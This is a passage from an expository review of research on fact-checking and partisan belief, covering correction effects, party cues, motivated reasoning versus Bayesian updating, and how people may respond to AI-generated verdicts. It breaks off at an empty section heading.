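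*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists several possible reasons why people heed fact-checkers they distrust. Some Republicans may report distrust mainly to express loyalty to their party. Others may think that fact-checkers are competent but choose their targets unfairly, so they can reasonably believe a particular warning and still call fact-checking biased. A warning may also prompt people to look harder at a headline and notice that it is implausible. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

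Studies of particular platforms have been less encouraging. He and colleagues cite two in which labels from Facebook and pre-Musk Twitter worked less well on Republicans. In the Twitter study, the "disputed" tag may not have reduced belief in false stories, and it made only Democrats and independents less willing to share them.

In 2025, Hegemann tested labels on 1,450 Republicans in a simulated social media feed (*The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*). Most of the posts contained misleading statements that Trump had actually made. Among participants who engaged with any posts, the rate of liking, sharing or commenting on unlabelled false posts was 57.5%. The rate was about one percentage point lower for posts with labels from professional fact-checkers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Engagement is an imperfect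 measure because a comment saying "this is false" also counts.

According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), Meta reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post stop when they see a fact-checker's warning. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organization, and the figure has no control group, so some of those users might have stopped at any message that interrupted them.

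### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments measure belief within minutes of the correction. When researchers ask again later, the effect has usually shrunk. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) describes an experiment that varied the delay before measuring belief. In the immediate test, people who had read a false claim rated their belief in it at 3.88 on average, compared with 1.92 for those who had also read a fact-check. After a delay, the ratings were 5.06 and 3.82. Belief rose in both groups, but more among those who had read the fact-check, so the gap narrowed from about 2 points to 1.2.

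Other people in the experiment read only the fact-check. They rated the claim at 2.37 immediately and 3.99 after the delay. The second rating was not significantly different from the 4.29 given by people who had read nothing, so the fact-check had lost nearly all its effect. But repeating the claim in the fact-check had not made it more believable, which is another way researchers had feared corrections might backfire.

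The effects of corrections lasted longer in some studies than in others. In Wood and Porter's four-country study, most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately and that the effects had largely faded within two weeks. Simple reminders of the correction made the effects last significantly longer.

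Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) studied corrections again during the 2020 American election, using panel surveys of roughly 1,600 to 2,600 people each. Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can track beliefs over time. Earlier work had suggested that corrections make both Democrats and Republicans more accurate, that the effects fade but remain detectable, and that opinions of the corrected politician barely change.

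False beliefs can survive corrections that work, partly because the effects fade. A person may accept a fact-check without resistance, forget it by the end of the month, and hear the original claim again from a politician she likes.

### When people can look away

Participants in a survey experiment have little choice about seeing the correction, but elsewhere they could scroll past it or never see it. If a fact-check lowers belief by 0.6 points among those who read it, but only one in ten people who believe the claim read it, average belief among them falls by 0.06 points. Walter and colleagues found that effects became negligible as studies came closer to the way people encounter fact-checks in real life.

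Survey respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Nyhan and colleagues could not rule this out, though they cite evidence that it is fairly rare in online experiments.

The people fact-checkers most need to reach may also be the least likely to read fact-checks. In Martel and Rand's preliminary study, the less participants trusted fact-checkers, the less likely they were to choose to see warning labels. In the main experiments, such labels changed beliefs even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Exposure to false news is also concentrated in fairly small groups who follow unreliable websites, so an average across the general public may not describe them well.

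## Party cues and the choice of fact-checker

In most of the large experiments after 2016, the correction came from a journalist, an official report or a fact-checker who claimed to take no side. In ordinary political argument, though, the person disputing a claim often belongs to a party, and the audience knows which one. A party cue is a source cue that tells people which party a speaker belongs to or what position a party leader has taken. Researchers study party cues by keeping a correction roughly the same and changing who delivers it.

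### Politicians who speak against their own side

In the summer of 2009 a rumour spread that Barack Obama's health care reforms would force elderly Americans to discuss euthanasia with government officials. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, wrote that a "death panel" would decide who deserved care. The rumour was false, but in a poll a year later a third of the public believed in the panels and another 22% were unsure.

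Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested who could best refute the rumour by surveying 1,701 Americans in May 2010. Some read a news story that only quoted people spreading the rumour. Others read a version that added a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, an organization for older Americans. Two more groups read the corrected story with a quote at the end dismissing the rumour. The quote came from a Republican senator, John Isakson, in one group and a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer, in the other. Both men had helped draft the part of the law that the rumour distorted.

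Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, 46% of those who read only the rumour rejected it. This rose to 60% with the non-partisan correction, whether or not the Democrat's quote was added, and to 69% with the Republican's quote. The difference between the Republican and Democratic versions was not statistically significant. In the full sample, which included people who had probably skimmed the story, all three corrections worked about equally well.

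The Republican's quote seemed to work best on both Democrats and Republicans, although these groups were too small for a firm comparison. If people simply followed their own party, Democrats should have responded more to the Democrat, Blumenauer. Berinsky attributes this to politicians being more believable when they speak against their own interests.

This can be a reasonable way to judge a speaker. Suppose a reader thinks the rumour is as likely to be true as false. She expects a Democrat to deny it 95% of the time if it is false and 90% of the time if it is true, because his party needs the law to be popular. His denial should raise her confidence that the rumour is false only from 50% to 51%. She expects a Republican to deny it half the time if it is false, but only 5% of the time if it is true. If he denies it, her confidence should rise to 91%.

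The Democrat's quote may also have reduced support for the health care law. Among attentive people, 48% of those who read the Republican's correction supported the law, compared with 37% of those who read the Democrat's, a statistically significant gap. Yet 60% of the second group had rejected the rumour, so a partisan can apparently get a fact across while making his cause less popular. Berinsky questioned 699 people again about a week later and found that all the corrections had lost much of their effect. The Republican version was still the most effective, but the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

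### Claims and corrections about Donald Trump

A claim can also carry a party cue. In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) showed 1,776 Americans four false and four true statements that Trump had made in 2015, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Half the participants were told that the statements were Trump's, and the others saw them without a name. According to PsyPost's *Study shows information sources affect voters*, Republicans rated their belief in the false statements at about 6 out of 10 with Trump's name attached and about 4.5 without it. Among Democrats, adding his name lowered belief even in the true statements, from about 7 to 6.

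Participants then read short explanations of why each statement was true or false, citing non-partisan sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The explanations substantially reduced belief in the false statements in both parties and did not backfire. A week later, belief had partly returned, and people in every group judged the statements less accurately if they had seen them under Trump's name. His supporters had accepted corrections of his claims but remained about as likely to vote for him.

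In a second experiment, with 960 people, Swire and colleagues attributed all the statements to Trump and varied the source of the correction instead. Each explanation began "According to Democrats", "According to Republicans" or "According to a non-partisan fact-checking website". The source made little difference. Corrections from Republicans worked slightly better overall, but mainly among the 100 Republicans who did not support Trump. For Democrats and for Trump supporters, all three sources worked about equally well.

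This is weak support for Berinsky's idea, since a Republican who corrects Trump is also speaking against his party. Swire and colleagues suggest that their mixture of claims may not have conflicted enough with core Republican positions to make the correction surprising. The sources also differed in that Isakson was a named senator who had worked on the law, while "Republicans" could mean anyone in the party. In July 2016, many prominent Republicans were also openly criticizing Trump.

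### Evidence that contradicts a party leader

Party cues often compete with evidence. A Trump voter who sees the FBI's crime figures may also know that Trump says crime is out of control. She might take both into account, or her loyalty might make her dismiss figures she would otherwise have believed.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities, using 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden took part. Before giving an opinion on an issue, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. The results can be described with the equation

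opinion = *a* + *b*·*L* + *m*·*M* + *k*·*L*·*M*

where *L* is 1 for people who saw the leader's position and *M* is 1 for people who saw the message. The effect of the leader's position alone is *b*, and the effect of the message alone is *m*. The last term, *k*, is the amount by which knowing the leader's position changes the effect of the message.

One issue was whether the military should waterboard suspected terrorists, a practice Trump has defended. Suppose Trump voters' support averages 4.0 on a seven-point scale, hearing his view raises it by 0.6, and reading a message against waterboarding lowers it by 0.4. If people treat these as separate pieces of evidence, *k* is zero and those who see both will average 4.2. If loyalty makes them ignore the message completely, *k* is 0.4 and they will average 4.6.

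Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no evidence that leaders' positions made the messages less persuasive. People moved toward the message's position by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. The results held up when Brailey and Kelly (2024) re-analysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*. The leader's position often had a larger effect than the message, so people who saw both could end up closer to their leader than people who saw neither. Someone who looked only at their final opinions might wrongly conclude that they had ignored the message.

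These were opinions about policy, which people can change without accepting or rejecting any particular fact. Participants also saw only the leader's position, without the justifications that partisan media usually supply, a limitation noted in MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). In the 2016 crime experiment, by contrast, Paul Manafort gave Trump supporters a reason to distrust the FBI. A leader may weaken a fact-check more by attacking its source than by taking the opposite view.

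NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments in which Americans relied less on party cues after reading factual details about a policy. Making people think harder had no significant effect. This differs slightly from the 2023 result, because if cues and information simply added together, the details would not have changed the cue's effect. Perhaps people use the party label to guess what a policy contains, so they need it less after reading a description of the policy but still need it after reading an argument against it.

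### Fact-checkers with a party label

Most fact-checkers are not politicians, but many readers think they favour one party. Lee tested what happens when readers are certain of it, in a 2025 paper on an experiment with 216 Americans. Some participants read that a "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. Others read the reverse about a "Red Fact-Checker". They then rated the accuracy of six true and six false headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. Both fact-checkers gave identical warnings on the false headlines, and a third group saw no warnings. The average ratings of the false headlines were:

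| False headline | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the reader's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the reader's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Favours the other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The top row shows responses to uncongenial verdicts, in which the fact-checker rejects a story that suits the reader. Ratings were 1.60 points lower with a warning from the reader's own side and 1.43 points lower with one from the other side, a difference that was not significant. No warning backfired. The effects in the bottom row are smaller, partly because readers already doubted these headlines, so their ratings had less room to fall.

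In the bottom row, only the fact-checker from the other side had a statistically significant effect. This was clearest among conservatives, who rated false pro-liberal headlines 2.45 on average without a warning and 1.73 with one from the Blue Fact-Checker. A liberal fact-checker who rejects a story that helps liberals is speaking against their own side's interest, as Isakson was. Liberals showed a similar pattern with the Red Fact-Checker, but it was not statistically significant.

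The groups were small, with 68 people seeing a fact-checker from their own side, 72 seeing one from the other side, and 76 seeing none. Comparisons within each ideology had only 30 to 38 people per group. An experiment of this size could miss a difference of a few tenths of a point between friendly and hostile fact-checkers, but it does show that people didn't simply ignore the hostile one. The fact-checkers may also have seemed fairer than their descriptions suggested, because each corrected three headlines favouring each side.

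A larger British experiment reached a similar result with real newspapers. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction during the 2017 general election of the claim that migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under "unprecedented pressure". Three groups read the same correction, attributed to an independent fact-checker, the left-leaning Guardian or the right-leaning Daily Telegraph. On a five-point scale, it moved people toward disbelieving the claim by 0.19 points when attributed to the fact-checker, 0.28 for the Guardian and 0.30 for the Telegraph. The differences between the sources were not statistically significant. All three effects had disappeared when the 1,841 participants answered again, on average 16 days later.

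However, people who had voted to leave the European Union resisted the correction when it seemed to come from the Guardian, though they accepted it from the Telegraph and from the independent fact-checker. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it could be due to chance, and Conservative voters showed no such resistance. But the verdict was least welcome to Leave voters, and the Guardian had mostly published articles against leaving. If the result is real, a hostile source can sometimes block a correction that would otherwise work.

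A messenger's party affects trust more than persuasion. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Americans rated messages about a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, but their support for the technology was only 0.37 points higher. For Democrats, the differences were 1.26 and 0.41. People who can choose a source may pick the one they trust more, even if a less trusted source would have persuaded them almost as much.

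### Choosing, sharing and flagging

*Misinformation and polarization in a high-choice media environment* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2020) reports two experiments in which 1,117 participants read political news that either matched or contradicted their attitudes. Some participants had to see a fact-check, while others could choose whether to see one. The fact-checks could reduce agreement with false news that matched the reader's attitudes. Participants who had a choice tended to select fact-checks that confirmed their attitudes and avoid those that did not, although this depended on the issue.

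Having the choice made no difference to participants' political beliefs, even though avoiding fact-checks should have weakened their average effect. Perhaps enough participants picked the unwelcome fact-check anyway, or the weakening was too small to detect.

People may also avoid a subject altogether. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined surveys with records of online behaviour around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Most Trump supporters encountered little content about election fraud, whether articles alleging it or corrections.

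People are also selective about which fact-checks they share. Shin and Thorson (2017), in *Partisan Selective Sharing*, examined Twitter messages from the 2012 presidential election and found that partisans shared fact-checks that praised their own candidate or made the opponent look bad, so their followers saw a one-sided selection. Such a selection can mislead even if every fact-check in it is accurate. A Democrat who shares ten correct verdicts against Republicans and none against Democrats gives her followers a distorted picture of which party lies more.

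People also share fact-checks for reasons other than partisanship. *Reinforcing Attitudes in a Gatewatching News Era* linked the Facebook and Twitter activity of 783 people to their survey answers. People's "need for orientation", their wish for guidance on a subject that seems both important and uncertain, predicted sharing better than the strength of their ideology did.

Social media users also help to decide which posts get fact-checked. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, studied Birdwatch, a Twitter programme in which volunteers wrote notes on misleading posts and rated one another's notes. Volunteers were more likely to call a post misleading if its author supported the opposing party, and more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its writer did. The partisanship of the people involved predicted these judgements far better than the content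 of the posts and notes.

People with a partisan motive can still be right when they flag a claim. Republicans may be better than Democrats at spotting false Democratic claims because they have more reason to look, and Democrats may be better at spotting false Republican claims for the same reason. But if one side has fewer volunteers, more of the other side's false claims may go unchallenged.

### Why choices look more partisan than beliefs

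These studies suggest that people are more selective about which verdicts they seek out and share than about how much they change their beliefs after reading one. Hameleers and van der Meer provide the clearest support because they measured choice and belief in the same experiments. Comparing other studies shows a large but less direct contrast. In Lee's experiment, a fact-checker from the other side reduced readers' belief in false headlines that suited their politics about 90% as much as one from their own side did. In He and colleagues' study, liberals overwhelmingly chose the left-leaning chatbot.

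Part of this contrast arises because a slight difference in trust can produce a completely one-sided choice. Suppose the Trump voter thinks that one fact-checker is right 80% of the time and another 75% of the time. If she can consult only one, she should pick the first every time, even though a verdict from the second should change her mind nearly as much. Sharing and flagging also exaggerate partisanship, because people use them to win arguments as well as to find out what is true.

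Some of the evidence fits less well. In He and colleagues' study, conservatives were much less one-sided than liberals. Hameleers and van der Meer found selective choice on only some issues. As for belief, Leave voters resisted the Guardian, and Martel and Rand's warning labels worked less well on people who distrusted fact-checkers.

The studies also observed different kinds of people. Most of the belief experiments recruited members of online survey panels, many of whom care little about politics. The Twitter studies followed people who chose to post about an election or volunteer as fact-checkers, and who are probably more partisan than average. In a belief experiment, they might discount unwelcome verdicts more than the usual participants do.

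## Motivated reasoning or ordinary updating: telling them apart

In several of the experiments described so far, people trusted a source less when its verdict went against their side. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but a reader who only wants to be right may respond the same way, because a surprising statement is a reason to doubt its source. For example, a sensible listener with no stake in the weather would trust a stranger who says it is raining frogs less than one who says it is raining.

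Suppose the Trump voter has read for months that crime in Washington is soaring. If a chatbot then tells her it has fallen, she has a similar reason to doubt the chatbot. Her sources may be poor and her belief false, but her doubt does not show that she wants crime to be high. To show that, a researcher would need to know how she would have responded if she had held the same beliefs but not cared which side they favoured.

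### Two readers with no axe to grind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a standard for how an unmotivated reader should respond. For example, a fact-checker might be either good, with verdicts that are right 90% of the time, or useless, with verdicts that are right half the time. Two readers, Ann and Ben, think the checker is equally likely to be good or useless. Ann gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, and Ben gives it 20%. The checker then calls the claim false.

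If the claim is true, the chance of this verdict is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Ann weights these figures by her own beliefs:

- the claim is true and the checker calls it false: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- the claim is false and the checker calls it false: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Her belief in the claim is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. She can revise her opinion of the checker in the same way. The chance that the checker is good and gives this verdict is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.13, so her belief that the checker is good falls from 50% to 0.13 / 0.38, or about 34%.

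By the same steps, Ben's belief in the claim falls from 20% to about 10%, and his trust in the checker rises from 50% to about 60%. Both readers have moved toward the verdict, but Ann's trust in the checker has fallen while Ben's has risen, even though neither of them cares whether the claim is true. Trump supporters in the 2016 crime experiment responded much as Ann does, accepting the FBI's figures while rating the article lower.

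Suppose the checker then calls a second claim false, one that both readers had given a 50% chance of being true. After the first verdict, Ann expects the checker to be right about 64% of the time and Ben about 74%, so Ann's belief in the second claim falls to 36% and Ben's to 26%. Someone who saw only the second verdict might call Ann stubborn, but she is drawing a reasonable conclusion from the first.

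The example also complicates comparisons between welcome and unwelcome verdicts. If the checker had called the first claim true, Ann's belief would have risen only 10 points, from 80% to 90%, compared with the 17 points she moved toward the unwelcome verdict. The welcome verdict would have moved her less because she already thought it more likely. Researchers who find that people move equally far toward both kinds of verdict therefore cannot be sure that people give both kinds equal weight.

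### Why common experiments cannot settle it

Motivated and unmotivated people can give the same answers, so researchers cannot tell from the answers alone who was motivated. They call this problem observational equivalence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that psychologists have recognized it since at least 1993.

In a review of research on climate change opinions, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. Someone who thinks climate scientists exaggerate to win grants will discount their reports, even if she would be glad to learn the truth either way. The two explanations suggest different remedies. She might listen to a source she trusts, whereas a motivated reader would look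 for faults in that source too.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticized two common experimental designs. In outcome switching, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but some people read that its conclusion suits their party and others that it doesn't. In party cue designs, only the source of the information changes. Because people are assigned at random, researchers can tell that the switch caused the difference in ratings. But to infer motivated reasoning, they must assume that it did so only by changing what people wanted to believe. Switching a study's conclusion also changes whether it fits what people already believed, and switching the source can change how reliable they think the information is.

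This criticism applies to the 1979 death penalty experiment and to much of the evidence in the 2018 meta-analysis of partisan bias. Ditto (2019) defended the meta-analysis against critics, arguing that it used the studies least vulnerable to a Bayesian explanation and that most scientists and laypeople regard such studies as demonstrations of bias. The second argument is weak, because Ann would also seem biased to most people who saw only her opinion of the checker.

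One approach is to compare people's final beliefs with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give them. *Bayesian or biased?* used this benchmark to test the theory that clever partisans are more biased because they are better at rationalizing. It measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the intuitive answer is usually wrong. People who scored higher ended up closer to the benchmark, and the paper found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. Taber and Lodge had found that politically sophisticated people's attitudes became more extreme, but knowing a lot about politics is different from being inclined to check one's first thought.

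Partisans may also say things they don't believe in order to support their side. In earlier experiments, paying people for correct answers often shrank the gap between the parties considerably. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that this would not work for claims people had never seen before. They asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to judge 20 politically sensitive statements, and paying for accuracy did little to reduce partisan belief in the unfamiliar ones. This suggests the beliefs were sincere, but it doesn't show that they were motivated, since a person can sincerely judge a new claim by what she already thinks of the two parties.

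Scholars still disagree about how common motivated reasoning is. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research does not justify calling it pervasive or inevitable. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, defends the theory that party loyalty biases people's beliefs. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a test for motivated reasoning can succeed only if the experimenter changes people's motivation directly, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

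### How a small bias becomes a large gap in trust

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models what happens when people keep judging sources as Ann and Ben do. In the model, readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality think better of it when its reports match their expectations. A newspaper that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward its readers' beliefs, even though the slant can leave everyone worse off, including the newspaper. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth. For example, a weather forecaster gains little by promising sunshine to people who expect it, because they will see the actual weather the next day.

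Political claims are rarely so easy to check. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) model a person who follows one news story after another without ever learning the truth for certain. She tests each source against her own judgement, which she wrongly assumes has no political bias.

Suppose her judgement has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfectly accurate source would then agree with her at a correlation of only 0.1. Suppose also that her judgement leans slightly to the right, with a correlation of 0.05 with whatever conclusion suits conservatives. A source that always reports the conservative conclusion will agree with her at 0.05. This is half the agreement she would expect from a perfect source, so she estimates its accuracy at 0.5. She estimates the accuracy of an equally uninformative source that always reports the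 liberal conclusion at -0.5, and decides that it tends to report the opposite of the truth.

Her original bias was tiny, but she now has very different opinions of two equally useless sources. Reading both would not necessarily help. Gentzkow and colleagues show that getting news from varied sources can leave such gaps unchanged or even widen them. They also find that people, even biased ones, generally disagree little about the facts if they all follow the same unbiased source.

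Both explanations can therefore be right. The slight bias in the person's judgement may come from motivated reasoning, and ordinary inference about sources can then amplify it.

### News about one's own guess

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated motivated reasoning from ordinary updating by giving people news that should not change an unmotivated reader's trust in its source. In one question, participants read that the American murder rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the rate in 2016. They had to give their median guess, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

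Suppose a participant guesses 50. She then sees a message that the correct answer is greater than 50, and has to estimate the chance that it came from True News, which is always right, rather than Fake News, which is always wrong. True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. By her own account, the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50, so the message gives her no reason to trust the source more or less.

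Ann doubted the checker because the verdict contradicted a claim she thought 80% likely. Thaler removes that reason by telling each participant a claim they consider exactly 50% likely. If people still trust the source more when the news suits their party, their existing beliefs about the answer cannot explain the difference.

Thaler ran the main experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. Across nine political topics, including refugees, climate change and gun laws, these 897 rated congenial messages 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than uncongenial ones. The gap was wider among stronger partisans. Participants trusted congenial political messages about 4 points more than messages about neutral facts, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and uncongenial ones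 about 5 points less. They had a financial reason to answer honestly, because accurate estimates raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

People also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics. Someone who overestimates the murder rate will hear from Fake News that it is even higher than she thinks, and she will prefer that message if she overestimates the rate partly because she wants to believe it is high.

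Half the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. Thaler scored each response as 1 if the guess moved in the direction of the message, 0 if it stayed the same and -1 if it moved the other way. The average was about 0.12 higher for congenial messages, but even for uncongenial ones it was roughly 0.6, so most people moved toward news they disliked. When Thaler accounted for how much people trusted each message, this difference almost disappeared. Motivation seems to have affected beliefs mainly by changing trust in the source.

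Some participants probably did not understand what a median is. However, the results were similar when a participant's guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower estimates, so confusion between the median and the mean is less likely to matter. It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily, and that seeing any message made them think again and move closer to their party's usual answer. But they did not spend longer on congenial messages, and the main findings held in a repeat with new participants a year later.

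The 9-point gap may not apply to real fact-checks. Thaler's messages came without evidence or reasons, so participants had little basis for judging them except what they wanted to be true. According to Kunda's theory, wishes should matter most in that situation. They should matter less when a chatbot cites the FBI's figures.

### Truth sensitivity and the threshold for accepting a claim

A newer experiment randomly assigned the identities themselves. Its results depend on signal detection theory, a method of analysing yes-or-no judgements. The theory assumes that each claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that she calls it true if its plausibility exceeds her acceptance threshold. Her truth sensitivity is how well she distinguishes true claims from false ones.

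Let *H* be the share of true claims that she calls true, and *F* the share of false claims that she calls true. The standard formulas are

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about -1. Suppose a Republican accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones when they suit Republicans. Her sensitivity is 1 and her threshold is -0.5. When claims suit Democrats, she accepts 50% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones. Her sensitivity is still 1, but her threshold has risen to 0.5. She is equally good at spotting falsehoods in both sets of claims, but demands more of claims that favour the other side.

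Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, define partisan bias as this difference in thresholds. They studied it in four experiments with 2,423 people. Political agreement can affect the threshold much more than it affects sensitivity. In an experiment on politicians' statements, *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that agreement with people's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on their overall tendency to believe a statement, but only 0.08 on their ability to tell true statements from false ones. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports that people's truth sensitivity, their general threshold and their bias toward their own side each helped predict how much misinformation they accepted.

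A difference in how much evidence people demand does not prove motivated reasoning either. Democrats and Republicans follow different news and know different things. If a Democrat has often heard that Republican politicians lie about the economy, that alone may lead her to demand more evidence for their claims.

In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned 1,411 American adults to teams across two experiments, so members of different teams did not differ in what they already knew. Participants still had a lower threshold for accepting information that favoured their own team than information that went against it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, which quotes Hubeny, the arbitrary identities had shifted people's thresholds.

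This is better evidence of motivation than a comparison of real partisans, because differences in knowledge cannot explain it. Some participants may have been backing their team as they would in a game, without believing its claims. But people have usually belonged to a real party for years and care about it far more, so their motivation could be stronger. The experiments also tested whether people accept claims, and people may respond differently to a verdict that comes with reasons.

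### Reading and arguing

Little and Nunnari instead used real political information. Under Bayes' rule, the order of evidence should not affect people's final beliefs, because each piece multiplies the odds by some factor and the factors can come in any order. But if a voter dismissed every argument against a proposal after learning that her party supports it, the endorsement would influence her more if she heard it before the arguments than after them.

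In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, people considered real proposals from American ballots. The researchers varied whether examples of a proposal's supporters and opponents came from the participant's own party, and whether this information came before or after reasons for or against the proposal. An endorsement from the participant's own party had more than twice as much influence as a reason in favour. People also found reasons more persuasive when the reasons matched the endorsement. The order made no difference, so there was no sign that party loyalty had changed how people processed the reasons, although many earlier researchers would have called the greater persuasiveness of matching reasons motivated reasoning.

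The second experiment randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance seems to have affected how they read the evidence.

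Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning may arise mainly when people are arguing. This is hard to reconcile with Thaler's results, because those participants had nobody to argue with. But the ballot proposals had supporters and opponents in both parties, so people may not have cared much which answer their party preferred. Thaler, by contrast, chose topics on which the parties have well-known positions.

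If arguing does matter, the Trump voter may judge a chatbot's answer more fairly when she asks in private than when she tags Grok during an argument on X.

### Four predictions for AI verdicts

Motivated and unmotivated readers often behave alike, so we can predict how people will respond to AI verdicts without knowing which kind is more common.

Both parties will move their beliefs toward the AI's verdict. Anyone who thinks an AI is right more often than wrong should move at least a little, even if they dislike the answer. Motivated reasoning may reduce the movement, but most of Thaler's participants followed even unwelcome messages that came with no evidence. The prediction would be wrong if AI verdicts regularly left one party's beliefs unchanged or moved them away from the verdict.

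Trust in the AI will fall after verdicts that contradict people's beliefs, even among people who partly accept those verdicts. It should fall furthest among people who were most certain beforehand. If Ann had begun 95% sure of the claim, her trust that the checker was good would have dropped to 22%, while her belief in the claim would have fallen only to 89%. A proven record should prevent this loss of trust if readers are not engaged in motivated reasoning. If Ann had known for certain that the checker was right 90% of the time, her trust would not have changed, and her belief in the claim would have fallen from 80% to 31%. A motivated reader may also find reasons to doubt the record.

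People who have a choice will tend to pick AIs that agree with them. After one unwelcome verdict, Ann gives the checker a 34% chance of being good. Even if she only wants accuracy, she would do better to take her next question to an untested rival with a 50% chance. Walter, Edgerly and Saucier (2021), in *Trust, Then Verify*, distinguish "informing fact-checkers", who want to learn whether a claim is true, from "affirming fact-checkers", who want to confirm what they already believe. Both groups have reason to prefer an AI that agrees with them, so we can't infer people's motives from their choices alone.

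A partisan reputation will shrink the effect of an AI's verdicts without reversing it. Ann expected the checker to be right 70% of the time, and her belief fell from 80% to 63%. If she had expected only 60% accuracy because the checker was known to favour the other party, her belief would have fallen to 73%. The verdict would backfire only if she thought the checker was wrong more often than right. At an expected accuracy of 40%, hearing that the claim was false would raise her belief to 86%. Few people seem to think so badly of human fact-checkers, since even openly partisan ones lowered belief in false headlines among the other side's supporters. But in the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, people can come to see hostile sources as reliably wrong, so a backfire is most likely among committed partisans whom the same AI has contradicted many times.

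## Whether an AI label makes a verdict seem neutral

A partisan reputation makes a fact-checker's verdict less persuasive, so one that seems politically neutral should persuade more readers on both sides. Human fact-checkers struggle to seem neutral, especially to Republicans. A machine may have an advantage because it cannot vote and has no career to protect. To test this, researchers have shown people the same text labeled as written by either an AI or a person.

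### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed the MAIN model, which explains how features of a technology prompt quick judgements about whether to believe what it delivers. According to *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025), the model is among the theories used most often in studies of automated journalism. One of these quick judgements relies on the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. A Trump voter who follows it might think a newspaper wants to make Trump look bad but a computer just reports the numbers.

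However, a source can be impartial but inaccurate, like a coin toss used to check facts. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite*, an experiment on political news, people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. *Label Over Logic* (2026) reports that people who judged identical arguments, some with logical fallacies, gave the best overall ratings to those labelled as human-written.

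Cloudy, Banks and Bowman tested whether the machine heuristic could weaken the hostile media effect. People with firm views on an issue thought a story was less biased if they believed an AI journalist had written it, and the difference was largest among those with the most extreme views. *Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports further support from two more experiments, with 235 and 279 American adults.

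### The same fact-check under different labels

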